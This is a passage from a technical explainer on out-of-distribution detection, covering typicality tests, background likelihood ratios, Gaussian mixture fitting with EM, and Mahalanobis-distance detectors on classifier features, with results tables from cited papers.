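The typical-set explanation comes from the 2019 paper by Nalisnick and colleagues. They point out that a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates images resembling SVHN, even though it assigns SVHN images a higher density than CIFAR-10 images. Likewise, an all-black image had the highest density of any input they tested on a FashionMNIST model, but the model never generated one. We would expect this if these images were like the origin under a high-dimensional, zero-mean Gaussian, where the density is highest but samples almost never fall. Choi and colleagues had considered typicality earlier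 and concluded that it was not a crucial factor.

Kamkari and colleagues (2024) propose a geometric version of the same idea, in which OOD images lie on surfaces of much lower dimension than the surrounding space. The density near such a surface can be very high even though the region around it holds almost no probability. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ to a region that is ten times thinner than the main region in 100 directions and otherwise the same size. The density there is 10⁵⁰ times higher than in the main region, but the model will practically never generate a sample from it. Their detector estimates the local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the density extends around an input, and accepts the input only if both the likelihood and this dimension are high. According to Bomatter and colleagues, the estimate requires the full matrix of the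 flow's derivatives, which takes too much computation for modern continuous flows.

The example also suggests why training does not correct the error. Maximum likelihood training maximizes density only at the training images, and assigning 10⁻⁵⁰ of the probability elsewhere barely lowers it. A model can therefore be nearly perfect on ID data and still have an enormous density elsewhere. The explanations agree in this case, since the estimation error involves a tiny probability, produces a huge density, and favours simple images.

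### Testing for typicality

If samples lie in a typical set, a detector can reject inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. Nalisnick and colleagues turn this into a test for a batch of M inputs:

1. Train a generative model and estimate its entropy as the average of −log p(x) over the training images. (They found that this detected OOD data markedly better than averaging over images generated by the model.)
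2. Draw many batches of size M, with replacement, from ID images held back from training. For each batch, compute the absolute difference between its average of −log p(x) and the entropy.
3. Choose a threshold that 99% of these differences stay below.
4. Compute the same difference for the new batch and reject the batch if it exceeds the threshold.

In the Gaussian example with an OOD standard deviation of 0.95, scoring by this absolute difference raises the AUROC for a single input from 0.002 to 0.995. This case is easy because the mean log-density shifts by 150 nats, almost four times the spread of the ID log-densities. With an OOD standard deviation of 0.99, the shift is 31 nats, which is less than the spread, and the AUROC for a single input is 0.59. Averaging over batches of 25 inputs makes the random variation five times smaller and raises the AUROC to 0.995.

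Single photographs are harder still because CIFAR-10 includes both very simple and very complex images, so its likelihoods cover a wide range. In experiments by Bomatter and colleagues, typicality applied to one image at a time had an AUROC of 0.790 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, compared with 0.105 for the plain likelihood. For CIFAR-10 against CelebA, its AUROC was only 0.421, below the likelihood's 0.496. The likelihoods of these two datasets overlap, and CelebA's are more concentrated, so a typical face can have a likelihood closer to the CIFAR-10 average than a typical CIFAR-10 image does. In the SVHN test, the images that typicality ranked as most suspicious were CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds.

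Nalisnick and colleagues show that the typicality test can fail at any batch size if the typical set of the OOD distribution lies inside that of the model. A model with higher entropy has a larger typical set, which makes this more likely. They also report that results for the same pair of datasets vary drastically between types of generative model.

Using more than one likelihood per input can make a batch test more sensitive. K, S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use a probabilistic circuit, a model built from sums and products of simpler distributions over parts of the input. Each part has its own likelihood. The test averages these likelihoods over the batch and compares the averages with their expected values, which can be calculated exactly from the circuit without held-out ID data. The test still can't detect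 an OOD distribution that matches all of these averages, and it applies only to batches of discrete data.

### Dividing by a background model

A likelihood ratio deals with complexity by comparing two models of the same input. In Ren and colleagues' method, as Montazeran and Köthe describe it, the second model trains on inputs perturbed to destroy their meaningful structure, so it learns only background statistics. The detection score is log p(x) − log p_background(x). A plain wall or a blurred edge is easy for both models to predict and contributes little to the score, which should therefore reflect the structure specific to the ID data.

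An ideal background model for detecting SVHN would be trained on SVHN, but that requires the OOD data. In the Glow results above, the SVHN model assigns SVHN images a log-likelihood about 1,000 bits higher per image than the CIFAR-10 model does, so using it as the background model would greatly lower their likelihood-ratio scores.

Serrà and colleagues use a file compressor as the background model. A compressor that stores an image in c bits implicitly gives it a probability of 2⁻ᶜ, so subtracting the length of a PNG file from the image's negative log-likelihood is a form of likelihood ratio. Xiao and colleagues (2020) avoid a separate background model, but must fine-tune the original model on each test input to measure how much the input's likelihood improves.

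Kim and Yoon tested several of these methods on the same type of residual flow. The AUROCs below show that a correction can repair one pair of datasets and ruin another:

| ID dataset | OOD dataset | Likelihood | Typicality | Complexity correction | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.887 | 0.794 | 0.851 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.363 | 0.625 | 0.702 |
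| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 0.949 | 0.800 | 0.446 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.608 | 0.574 | 0.183 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 0.969 | 0.341 | 0.087 |

For MNIST against FashionMNIST, the plain likelihood works well, but the corrections for background and for complexity both reverse the ranking. The complexity correction seems sensitive to the implementation. Bomatter and colleagues obtained 0.782 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, similar to Kim and Yoon's result, but 0.077 for CelebA against SVHN, where Kim and Yoon report 0.800. The two groups used different flows, and neither explains the discrepancy.

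### Recent attempts to rescue the likelihood

Montazeran and Köthe asked whether a flow needs full training to detect OOD inputs. They trained Glow for 250 epochs (passes through the training data) and compared the final model with earlier versions. Their main detection score is the size of the likelihood's gradient with respect to the weights in each layer, rather than the likelihood itself. This size indicates how much the model would have to change to fit the input. For each layer, they fitted a normal distribution to the logarithm of this size on ID images, then looked for unusual values.

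With CIFAR-10 as ID and single images as input, the AUROC on SVHN fell from 0.865 after 100 epochs to 0.819 after full training. On CelebA it fell from 0.541 to 0.414, but on small ImageNet images it rose from 0.589 to 0.700. Many of the other differences were in the third decimal place. One example used the likelihood itself to compare CIFAR-10 with traffic signs, and there the AUROC fell from 0.631 after 50 epochs to 0.550 at the end of training.

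They attribute the likelihood result to the advantage of a density ratio over the true ID density, but this doesn't explain why a partly trained model should be closer to that ratio. Their partly trained models were trained for between 1 and 150 epochs, depending on the dataset and batch size, and it's unclear how to choose the right number without OOD data.

Kim and Yoon manipulate the entropy of the input instead. Their method measures how similar an image is to its nearest ID training image, using features from a classifier trained on ImageNet. It adds more noise to images with lower similarity and computes the noisy image's likelihood under the flow. This raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.026 to 0.992.

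Most of the improvement comes from the similarity measure. Without a flow, similarity matched or beat the full method on nine of the ten dataset pairs and had an AUROC of 0.995 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The full method still worked when the flow received only the noise. In a separate test, Kim and Yoon replaced the similarities with random numbers that had an AUROC of about 0.75, and the flow raised this to between 0.78 and 0.82. But the ID dataset in this test was SVHN, where the likelihood already works well.

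Bomatter and colleagues make better use of the flow by examining the whole latent vector instead of one likelihood. If an image is ID, its 3,072 latent values should look like independent draws from N(0, 1). A single image therefore provides a sample of 3,072 numbers, which removes much of the difficulty of testing one input at a time. The detector uses the Anderson-Darling statistic to test whether the values follow a normal distribution, and the variability of their frequency spectrum to test whether they are correlated. It converts both measures to quantiles of their distributions on ID images and uses the more extreme one.

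Checking the spectrum of the latent vector is more informative than checking its length. A vector with a length of 55.4 has a typical length even if it forms a checkerboard, but the pattern is easily visible in the spectrum. The AUROC was 0.946 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, 0.671 for CIFAR-10 against CelebA, and 0.986 for CelebA against SVHN. The flow often fails to turn large areas of constant background into proper noise, even in ID images, and the detector then rejects those images.

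Järve and colleagues found no reversal in their feature-space densities. Their diffusion model for CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.933 on SVHN. Across the CIFAR-10 benchmark, it averaged 0.873 on near-OOD and 0.917 on far-OOD data. Using only the density at the noise end of the diffusion process, without the volume term, raised these averages to 0.894 and 0.925.

The same approach failed on ImageNet-200, a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes, where the log-density averaged 0.522 on near-OOD and 0.638 on far-OOD data. The diffusion model may have been too small or poorly trained for so many classes, according to the paper. Training took nearly 19 hours on a GPU. A single Gaussian with a diagonal covariance matrix, fitted to the same features in under a minute on a laptop CPU, reached 0.709 and 0.772.

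## Fitting a Gaussian mixture and scoring with it

The single Gaussian that Järve and colleagues fitted to ImageNet-200 features beat their diffusion model at a tiny fraction of the cost. But a single Gaussian has only one peak, and training data often form several clusters, such as one for each kind of object. A Gaussian mixture model (GMM) can give each cluster its own Gaussian. Its density is

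p(x) = π₁ N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_K N(x; μ_K, Σ_K),

where N(x; μ, Σ) is the Gaussian density with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and the weights π_k are positive and sum to one. To draw a sample, we pick component k with probability π_k and then draw from its Gaussian.

Suppose the ID data follow 0.5 N(−3, 1) + 0.5 N(3, 1). The density is about 0.2 at each peak but 0.0044 at 0. The threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs is about 0.029, so the detector rejects 0. It accepts inputs between −4.96 and −1.04 and between 1.04 and 4.96.

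A single Gaussian with the same mean and variance is N(0, 10). Its variance is the sum of 1 from the spread within each component and 9 from the distance of the components from 0. This Gaussian is densest at 0, although only 2.5% of the data lie within 1.04 of 0. A threshold on its density that accepts 95% of ID inputs accepts everything between −4.64 and 4.64.

### Expectation-maximisation

We want the weights, means and covariances that maximise the log-likelihood of the N training inputs,

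ℓ = Σₙ log Σₖ πₖ N(xₙ; μₖ, Σₖ).

The sum inside the logarithm makes the best value of each parameter depend on the others, so there is no closed-form formula for the maximum. If we knew which component had produced each input, we could compute the mean and covariance of each group. Expectation-maximisation (EM) uses probabilities in place of these unknown labels.

For each input, let rₙₖ be non-negative numbers that sum to one over the components. Because the logarithm is concave,

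log Σₖ πₖ N(xₙ; μₖ, Σₖ) ≥ Σₖ rₙₖ log[πₖ N(xₙ; μₖ, Σₖ) / rₙₖ].

The algorithm alternates between two steps, each of which maximises the right-hand side over some of the unknowns:

1. Expectation: hold the parameters fixed and set rₙₖ = πₖ N(xₙ; μₖ, Σₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(xₙ; μⱼ, Σⱼ). This is the probability that component k produced xₙ, and it makes the two sides equal.
2. Maximisation: hold rₙₖ fixed and let Nₖ = Σₙ rₙₖ, the effective number of inputs in component k. Set πₖ = Nₖ/N, μₖ = (1/Nₖ) Σₙ rₙₖ xₙ and Σₖ = (1/Nₖ) Σₙ rₙₖ (xₙ − μₖ)(xₙ − μₖ)ᵀ.

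The second step computes a weighted count, a weighted mean and a weighted covariance for each component. These updates are simple because the logarithm on the right-hand side applies to one component at a time. The likelihood never falls, because the first step makes the bound equal to the log-likelihood and the second never lowers the bound.

Suppose the training inputs are −4, −2, 2 and 4, and we start with equal weights, means of −1 and 1, and variances of 1. The probability that the component at 1 produced the input at 2 is then 0.982, and the probability that it produced the input at −2 is 0.018. After one round, the means are −2.96 and 2.96 and both variances are 1.22. After two rounds, the means are −3.00 and 3.00 and both variances are 1.00, which is the mixture in the example above.

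### Starting values and the number of components

If we start both components at 0 instead, every probability in the first step is one half. Both components then get mean 0 and variance 10, and they stay there. The result is the single Gaussian again, with a log-likelihood of −10.3 instead of −8.4. EM converges to a nearby stationary point, which need not be the best one. The usual precaution is to run it from several starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood. *Act, Think or Abstain* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026) uses five random starts for a detector on a robot's vision-language features. Another common choice is to take the initial means from k-means clustering, a simpler algorithm that assigns each input to its nearest cluster centre.

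The likelihood can't tell us how many components to use, because its maximum never falls when we add one. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) therefore adds a penalty for each parameter:

BIC = m log N − 2ℓ,

where m is the number of free parameters, and lower is better. In one dimension, a Gaussian has two parameters and a mixture of two Gaussians has five. With 100 samples from the example distribution, the second component raises the log-likelihood by about 46 on average. This lowers BIC by 93, while the three extra parameters add only 14, so BIC favours two components.

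The BIC penalty is much larger for high-dimensional features. One more component with a full covariance matrix in 512 dimensions adds 131,841 parameters. With 50,000 training images, the extra component improves BIC only if it raises the average log-likelihood by more than 14 nats per image.

Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues (2026), in *Better than Average*, used BIC to choose the number of components for a mixture over a few summary statistics of an image-segmentation model's uncertainty. Izzo and colleagues instead chose three components by checking how well the detector separated successful robot runs from failed ones. BIC needs only ID data, but it measures how well the mixture fits those data, and a mixture that fits better doesn't always detect OOD inputs better. Tuning on failed runs optimizes detection directly, but the result may depend on which failures were available.

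### When a component collapses

The likelihood of a Gaussian mixture has no maximum unless we restrict the covariances. If we centre one component on a training input and shrink its variance, its density at that input grows without limit. The other components keep the density at the remaining inputs above zero, so the total likelihood also goes to infinity.

We can fit the four inputs above with a mixture that gives half its weight to N(0, 10) and half to a component centred on 4. Once the second component's standard deviation falls below about 0.07, this mixture has a higher likelihood than the sensible one with means of −3 and 3. Each further tenfold reduction in that standard deviation adds about 2.3 nats to the log-likelihood, or about 1,180 nats in 512 dimensions. Maximising likelihood alone therefore produces a useless density estimate.

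In high dimensions, a component's density can become infinite even if the component doesn't shrink onto a single point. A covariance estimated from n inputs has non-zero variance in at most n − 1 directions. A component with 500 inputs in 512 dimensions therefore has zero variance in at least 13 directions, and its density is infinite on the flat surface that contains those inputs.

The usual remedies all keep the variances away from zero. One adds a small constant to every variance on the diagonal of the covariance matrix Σ. Another, shrinkage, replaces Σ with (1 − ρ)Σ + ρvI, where v is the average variance and I is the identity matrix. Izzo and colleagues use ρ = 0.01. In *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, Meinke and Hein (2019) instead raise any eigenvalue of Σ (the variance along a principal direction) that is smaller than a millionth of the largest.

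The choice of floor affects detection as well as numerical stability. With Meinke and Hein's floor, if the ID data have no variance in some direction, a deviation of only a thousandth of the standard deviation in the widest direction counts as one standard deviation. A higher floor makes the detector less sensitive to noise in such directions, but also less sensitive to OOD inputs that differ from the ID data only in those directions.

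### Computing the detection score

The log-density of one Gaussian component in d dimensions is

log N(x; μₖ, Σₖ) = −½[Dₖ(x)² + log det Σₖ + d log 2π],

where Dₖ(x)² = (x − μₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (x − μₖ). The quantity Dₖ(x) is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures the distance from the mean in units of the component's spread in each direction.

A detector usually computes log p(x) and rejects inputs for which it falls below a threshold. Binda, Paneta and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Generative AI Applications in Preclinical Imaging through Hybrid Anomaly Detection*, do this for medical images of mice. They fit a mixture to simple image statistics such as entropy, median and variance, and flag any image whose likelihood falls below a chosen percentile. They give no detection rates, so the example doesn't show how well the method works.

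The calculation has to stay in logarithms. In the two-component example, the log-density at 100 is about −4,706, so a computer would round the density itself to zero. The standard solution is to factor out the largest term before adding the components.

Izzo and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest component instead of the log-density. This leaves out the weights and the log det Σₖ term, which can change the scores greatly. Suppose two components in 64 dimensions have the same weight, but one is three times as wide as the other in every direction. At the same Mahalanobis distance, the wider component's density is lower by a factor of e⁷⁰. A density threshold may then reject most inputs from the wide cluster, including typical ones, whereas a distance threshold applies the same cutoff to both clusters. The density threshold is still better if OOD inputs are spread evenly.

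### Far from the data

A Gaussian's log-density decreases with the square of the distance from its mean. A mixture has finitely many components, so its log-density also falls at least as fast as that of its widest component at large enough distances. With any positive density threshold, the detector therefore accepts only a bounded region and rejects everything sufficiently far away, whether or not the training data included anything like it.

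A classifier's confidence can behave in the opposite way. Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which make the logits piecewise linear functions of the input. As we move outwards along a straight line, the differences between logits eventually grow in proportion to the distance, and the softmax usually approaches 100% for one class. Meinke and Hein use Gaussian mixtures to prevent this. Their model combines the classifier's probabilities with a uniform guess over the M classes:

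p̂(y|x) = [p̂_c(y|x) p̂_in(x) + (λ/M) p̂_out(x)] / [p̂_in(x) + λ p̂_out(x)],

where p̂_c is the ordinary softmax output, p̂_in is a mixture for the ID data, p̂_out is a second mixture for OOD data, and λ is the assumed ratio of OOD to ID inputs. If the ID density is much higher, the classifier's output prevails. If the OOD density is much higher, every class gets a probability of about 1/M. The algebra gives

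p̂(y|x) ≤ (1/M)[1 + ((M − 1)/λ) · p̂_in(x)/p̂_out(x)],

so confidence must be low wherever the ratio of the two densities is small.

For this ratio to go to zero far from the data, every component of the OOD mixture must be wider than every component of the ID mixture, under the same measure of distance, because narrower Gaussians decay faster. If an ID component were the widest of all, the classifier would keep its full confidence far from the data. When the condition holds and λ is positive, the theorem gives a distance, computed from the two mixtures, such that no class can receive a probability above (1 + ε)/M if the input is farther than that from all the training data. This distance increases as ε gets smaller and as the widths of the two mixtures become more similar. The theorem makes no assumption about the classifier, so it covers ReLU networks too.

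To see how far away the guarantee starts, suppose there are ten classes, λ = 1, and each mixture has one component centred at the origin, with a standard deviation of 1 for ID data and 2 for OOD data. In one dimension, beyond a distance of 3.7 from the origin, no class can have a probability above 11%. In 3,072 dimensions, that distance rises to 75.4, while nearly all ID inputs lie within a few units of 55.4. At a distance of 70, the model's predictions are still almost identical to the classifier's, even though a threshold on the ID density alone would reject the input. The guarantee therefore covers far-OOD inputs, while near-OOD detection depends on the classifier.

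Meinke and Hein used 100 components in each mixture and trained them jointly with the classifier. At every training step, they forced each OOD component to be at least twice as wide as the widest ID component. Their OOD training data came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that also supplied the CIFAR images. To test the guarantee, they took 200 images of uniform noise and found the largest region around each in which their model's confidence was certain to stay at or below 1.1/M. They then searched these regions for images that each detector would mistake for ID data. The table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as ID:

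| Detector | Uniform noise | Worst case near noise | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum confidence of an ordinary classifier | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.958 | 0.873 |
| Mahalanobis distance on features | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.915 | 0.828 |
| Classifier trained for low confidence on OOD images | 0.988 | 0.000 | 0.988 | 0.953 |
| The same, with adversarial search during training | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.937 | 0.869 |
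| Meinke and Hein's model | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.942 |

The Mahalanobis detector also uses a Gaussian, but fits it to a network's features. It rejects inputs far from the data only in the space where we fit the density, so it can accept an image that is far away in pixel space if the image's features are close to an ID mean. The detector separates uniform noise from ID data perfectly, but fails completely when someone searches near the noise images for the one it handles worst.

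The worst-case test favours Meinke and Hein's model because they chose the regions where it has a guarantee. On natural OOD images, a classifier without mixtures, trained for low confidence on the same OOD data, does slightly better. The good results on SVHN and CIFAR-100 therefore seem to come mainly from the OOD training data, while the mixtures provide the guarantee.

### The cost of dimension

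A full covariance matrix is symmetric, so it has d(d + 1)/2 free parameters for d features. Each component therefore has 131,328 covariance parameters with 512 features and about 2.1 million with 2,048.

Even a singular matrix can be avoided and the estimate still be poor. Suppose we have 5,000 samples from a standard Gaussian in 512 dimensions. The true variance is 1 in every direction, but the estimated variances along the principal directions range from about 0.46 to 1.74. With 1,000 samples, the training inputs have an average squared Mahalanobis distance of exactly 512, while new inputs from the same distribution average about 1,050. A threshold set on the training inputs would reject nearly all new ID inputs, which is why the density-based recipe uses held-back data. (Held-back data correct the threshold but not the errors in the shape of the density.)

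Simpler covariances need fewer parameters:

| Covariance of one component | Parameters at 512 dimensions | Parameters at 2,048 dimensions | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 131,328 | 2,098,176 | None |
| Rank 10 plus diagonal | 5,587 | 22,483 | Correlations that ten shared factors cannot express |
| Diagonal | 512 | 2,048 | All correlations within the component |
| Spherical | 1 | 1 | Correlations and differences in scale |

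Suppose two features have variance 1 and correlation 0.9. An input at (2, −2) goes against the correlation, and its Mahalanobis distance is 8.9. An input at (2, 2) agrees with it and has a distance of only 2.1. A diagonal covariance gives both inputs a distance of 2.8. A mixture of diagonal components can recover some of the correlation, but it needs extra components placed along the line where the data lie.

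A low-rank covariance has the form WWᵀ + Ψ, where W has d rows and r columns and Ψ is diagonal. It models the correlations through r shared factors and treats the remaining variation in each feature as independent. Sharing one matrix between components also saves parameters. Meinke and Hein use a single covariance matrix for the whole model, so each component needs only a mean and one width. Sharing a full matrix is also common when each class has its own component.

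We can also reduce the dimension before fitting the mixture. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the data vary most and keeps only the coordinates along them. Izzo and colleagues reduce 1,728 features to 64 and report that this keeps 95% of the variance. A full covariance then has 2,080 parameters instead of about 1.5 million.

PCA keeps the directions in which ID inputs vary most, so it can discard directions that are especially useful for detecting OOD inputs. In a direction with little ID variance, even a small departure from the mean is unusual. If the ID data have variance 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, keeping only the first preserves 99.99% of the variance. But an input that is at the mean in the first direction and 1 unit from it in the second is 10 standard deviations away, and PCA maps it to the centre of the data.

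The distance between an input and its PCA reconstruction recovers some of this lost information. Binda and colleagues use this distance as a second detector on CLIP features. It measures only how far an input lies from the retained subspace, so it complements a mixture fitted within that subspace.

### Learning the features and the mixture together

PCA's directions do not depend on the mixture. Zong, Song and colleagues (2018) argue in *Deep Autoencoding Gaussian Mixture Model for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* that when dimension reduction and density estimation are learned separately, their goals are inconsistent and essential information can be lost. Their model, DAGMM, learns both together.

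An autoencoder compresses each input to a short code and reconstructs the input approximately from it. DAGMM appends measures of the reconstruction error to the code, so the resulting vector z includes some information about what the compression lost. A second network outputs the probability that z belongs to each mixture component. DAGMM uses these probabilities in place of EM's expectation step, then computes the weights, means and covariances with the same weighted averages as in the maximisation step. This lets gradient descent train the two networks together.

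The detection score is −log p(z), which Zong and colleagues call the energy. Despite the name, it is the negative log-likelihood of an ordinary Gaussian mixture, whose density already integrates to one. The training objective is the sum of the reconstruction error, the average energy and a penalty on the reciprocals of the variances.

The penalty prevents the kind of collapse described above. That collapse happens more easily here because the network can also move the data. If the encoder makes every code ten times smaller and the decoder scales it back up, the reconstruction stays the same, but the energy falls by 2.3 per code dimension. The mixture then appears to fit better, although the model has learned nothing new about the data.

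Most tests of DAGMM involve detecting anomalies in tabular data rather than OOD images. The usual metric is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged inputs that are anomalies) and recall (the share of anomalies that are flagged). *Rate-Distortion Optimization Guided Autoencoder for Isometric Embedding in Euclidean Latent Space* (2019) lists average F1 scores for DAGMM of 0.950 and 0.978 on two versions of KDDCup99, a set of network connections that includes intrusions. The averages are much lower on two medical datasets, 0.506 for arrhythmia and 0.476 for thyroid disease. The thyroid score is still far above chance, since only 2.5% of the cases are anomalies and flagging that share at random would score about 0.025.

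DAGMM's encoder is a nonlinear map, so the detector's scores also depend on the choice of coordinates. The method in *Rate-Distortion Optimization Guided Autoencoder* trains an autoencoder so that the density of the code has a known relationship to the density of the input. Its best version raised the F1 score from DAGMM's 0.476 to 0.670 on the thyroid data and from 0.950 to 0.964 on KDDCup99. This suggests that the choice of representation accounts for some of DAGMM's errors, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

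Other researchers found DAGMM hard to reproduce. *Detecting Anomalies Through Contrast in Heterogeneous Data* (2021) reports ten runs on KDDCup99 with two and with five components. Some runs matched the published F1 score, but the results varied considerably and depended on the settings.

In *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors* (2020), Škvára, Franců and colleagues tested 24 methods on 40 tabular datasets, trying up to 100 settings of each method per dataset. DAGMM's average rank was 19.8. The best method, a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the normal data, averaged 2.9, and distance to the nearest neighbours averaged 8.4. Škvára and colleagues could not explain DAGMM's poor performance and attributed it to differences in the experimental environment. They had compared their implementations with reference code where possible, or checked that their results were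 similar to the published ones. The comparison didn't include an ordinary Gaussian mixture, so we can't tell how much of the poor performance comes from training the encoder and mixture together.

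## Class-conditional Gaussians on classifier features

DAGMM needs a second network to work out which mixture component each input belongs to. If the training data have class labels, the labels can do this job. We take the features z of a trained classifier, leave the network unchanged, and give each of the C classes one Gaussian component. In the expectation step of EM, the probability that component c produced an input is then 1 if the input has label c and 0 otherwise. These values never change, so a single maximisation step gives the final answer:

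π_c = N_c/N

μ_c = (1/N_c) Σ_{n: yₙ=c} zₙ

Σ = (1/N) Σ_c Σ_{n: yₙ=c} (zₙ − μ_c)(zₙ − μ_c)ᵀ

Here N_c is the number of training inputs with label c. The covariance matrix Σ is tied, meaning all classes share it. The fit maximises the joint likelihood of the features and labels, needs no starting values and always gives the same result. EM could find a mixture with a higher likelihood for the features alone, but its components might no longer match the classes.

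### Why the classes share a covariance matrix

ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, and ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has 2,048 features. A covariance matrix estimated from one class would have zero variance in at least 749 directions. We couldn't invert it, so the Mahalanobis distance would be undefined.

Pooling the deviations from all the class means gives about 1.28 million samples for estimating one covariance matrix. If the true variance were 1 in every direction, the estimated variances would range only from about 0.92 to 1.08. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images per class, which is enough to estimate a separate matrix for each class with 512 features, but the estimated variances would be as inaccurate as in the earlier example with 5,000 samples.

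A tied covariance also gives every component the same log det Σ. This prevents a wide class from losing density merely for being wide, which happened with the mixture in 64 dimensions. However, it assumes that all classes have the same spread and the same correlations between features.

### The Mahalanobis score and its link to the classifier

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned this model into a detector. Its detection score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean,

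min_c D_c(z)², where D_c(z)² = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

and it rejects inputs for which this is large.

They justified the Gaussians by a link to linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which classifies inputs with exactly this model. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class c given z is proportional to π_c exp(−D_c(z)²/2). Expanding the square gives

D_c(z)² = zᵀΣ⁻¹z − 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c.

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when we normalise the probabilities. This leaves a softmax over the linear functions w_cᵀz + b_c, with w_c = Σ⁻¹μ_c and b_c = −½μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log π_c. The output layer of a neural classifier has the same form, so Lee and colleagues suggest that the classifier's features may also follow tied Gaussians. In support, they found that assigning each image to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as the softmax classifier.

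However, many other distributions give the same classifier. If we multiply the joint density of features and labels by any positive function of z and renormalize, the class probabilities given z stay the same. We can therefore infer little about the overall density of z from good classification. But the detector relies on the term zᵀΣ⁻¹z, which cancels in the classifier.

The original results are now mainly of historical interest. These are for a ResNet with 34 layers, with CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD:

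| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.899 | 67.5% |
| Liang and colleagues' tuned softmax method | 0.967 | 13.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance, last-layer features | 0.939 | 45.5% |
| With a small change to the input | 0.983 | 7.7% |
| With several layers combined | 0.984 | 8.6% |
| With both | 0.991 | 3.6% |

The change to the input moves each pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the distance, which separated ID from OOD images better in these tests. The combined version sums the distances from several layers, weighted by a logistic regression.

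Lee and colleagues tuned the settings of both additions on 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from the OOD dataset used in the test. They also tried replacing these OOD images with adversarial images, which are ID images altered to fool the classifier. With CIFAR-100 as ID and SVHN as OOD, this lowered the full method's AUROC from 0.984 to 0.844.

Most of the tests used far-OOD data, including the resized LSUN images that Zhang and colleagues later dropped because the images contained artefacts. Near-OOD data were much harder. *SSD* (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021) lists an AUROC of 0.553 for Lee and colleagues' method with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, compared with 0.780 for the softmax probability. Most later detectors of this kind use only the last-layer features.

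### The nearest class or the whole mixture

The detector uses the distance to one class, whereas the mixture density adds up contributions from all of them. With equal weights, the log-likelihood is

log p(z) = constant − ½D_min² + log Σ_c exp(−½(D_c² − D_min²)),

where D_min is the distance to the nearest class mean. The last term is close to 0 if one class is much nearer than the rest, and it reaches log C if all the classes are equally near.

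The nearest-class distance and the mixture log-likelihood can rank inputs differently when several classes are about equally near, although *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) presents a theorem that the two always give the same order. Suppose input A has a squared distance of 10 from one class and is very far from the others, while input B has a squared distance of 11 from each of five classes. A is nearer to its closest class, but B has about three times the density.

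With equal weights, the two rankings can disagree only if the squared nearest distances differ by less than 2 log C, or 13.8 for 1,000 classes. If ID features follow the model in 2,048 dimensions, their squared distances from their own class means have a standard deviation of 64, so the choice of ranking affects relatively few comparisons. Unequal weights can add to the disagreement, since dividing a class's weight by 100 lowers its density as much as adding 9.2 to the squared distance.

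If the model is correct and OOD features are uniformly distributed, the mixture density is a better score than the nearest distance, by the Neyman-Pearson lemma. The GEM detector keeps this density's sum over classes. But if OOD images tend to combine traits of several classes, the sum makes them look more in-distribution, and the nearest distance may detect them better. *MahaVar* (2026) uses the variance of the distances to the classes, assuming that an ID input should be much closer to one class than to the rest.

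### Doing without labels

Sehwag and colleagues replace class labels with clusters. They train the network by contrastive learning, which makes the features of two altered copies of the same image similar and those of different images dissimilar. They then scale each feature vector to length 1, group the vectors with k-means, and fit a Gaussian to each group.

More clusters improved detection with features from the first three blocks of the network but made it worse with features from the last block. Since the last block gave the best results overall, the final detector uses a single Gaussian for all ID data.

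With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, this detector had an AUROC of 0.906, the same as a Mahalanobis detector on a network trained with labels. With the datasets swapped, its AUROC was 0.696, compared with 0.553 for the labelled network. But on ImageNet-O, a set of difficult images from outside ImageNet's classes, its AUROC was 0.452, compared with 0.755 for the labelled network. Labels were therefore unnecessary for the two CIFAR pairs but important for ImageNet-O.

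Sehwag and colleagues also tested whether a few OOD examples would improve detection. They fitted a second Gaussian to five images from each OOD class, plus altered copies of those images, and scored each input by its distance to the ID Gaussian minus its distance to the OOD Gaussian. For CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC from 0.696 to 0.783. Shrinkage of the second covariance matrix was essential because there were far fewer images than features.

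### Subtracting a background Gaussian

A second Gaussian can help even without OOD examples. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, fit it to all the ID features together, ignoring the labels. If its mean is μ₀ and its covariance is Σ₀, the relative Mahalanobis distance is

min_c [D_c(z)² − D₀(z)²], where D₀(z)² = (z − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (z − μ₀).

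This is the log-likelihood ratio between the nearest class and the background, up to a constant and a factor of −½. It uses the earlier idea of dividing by a background model's likelihood, but on features instead of pixels.

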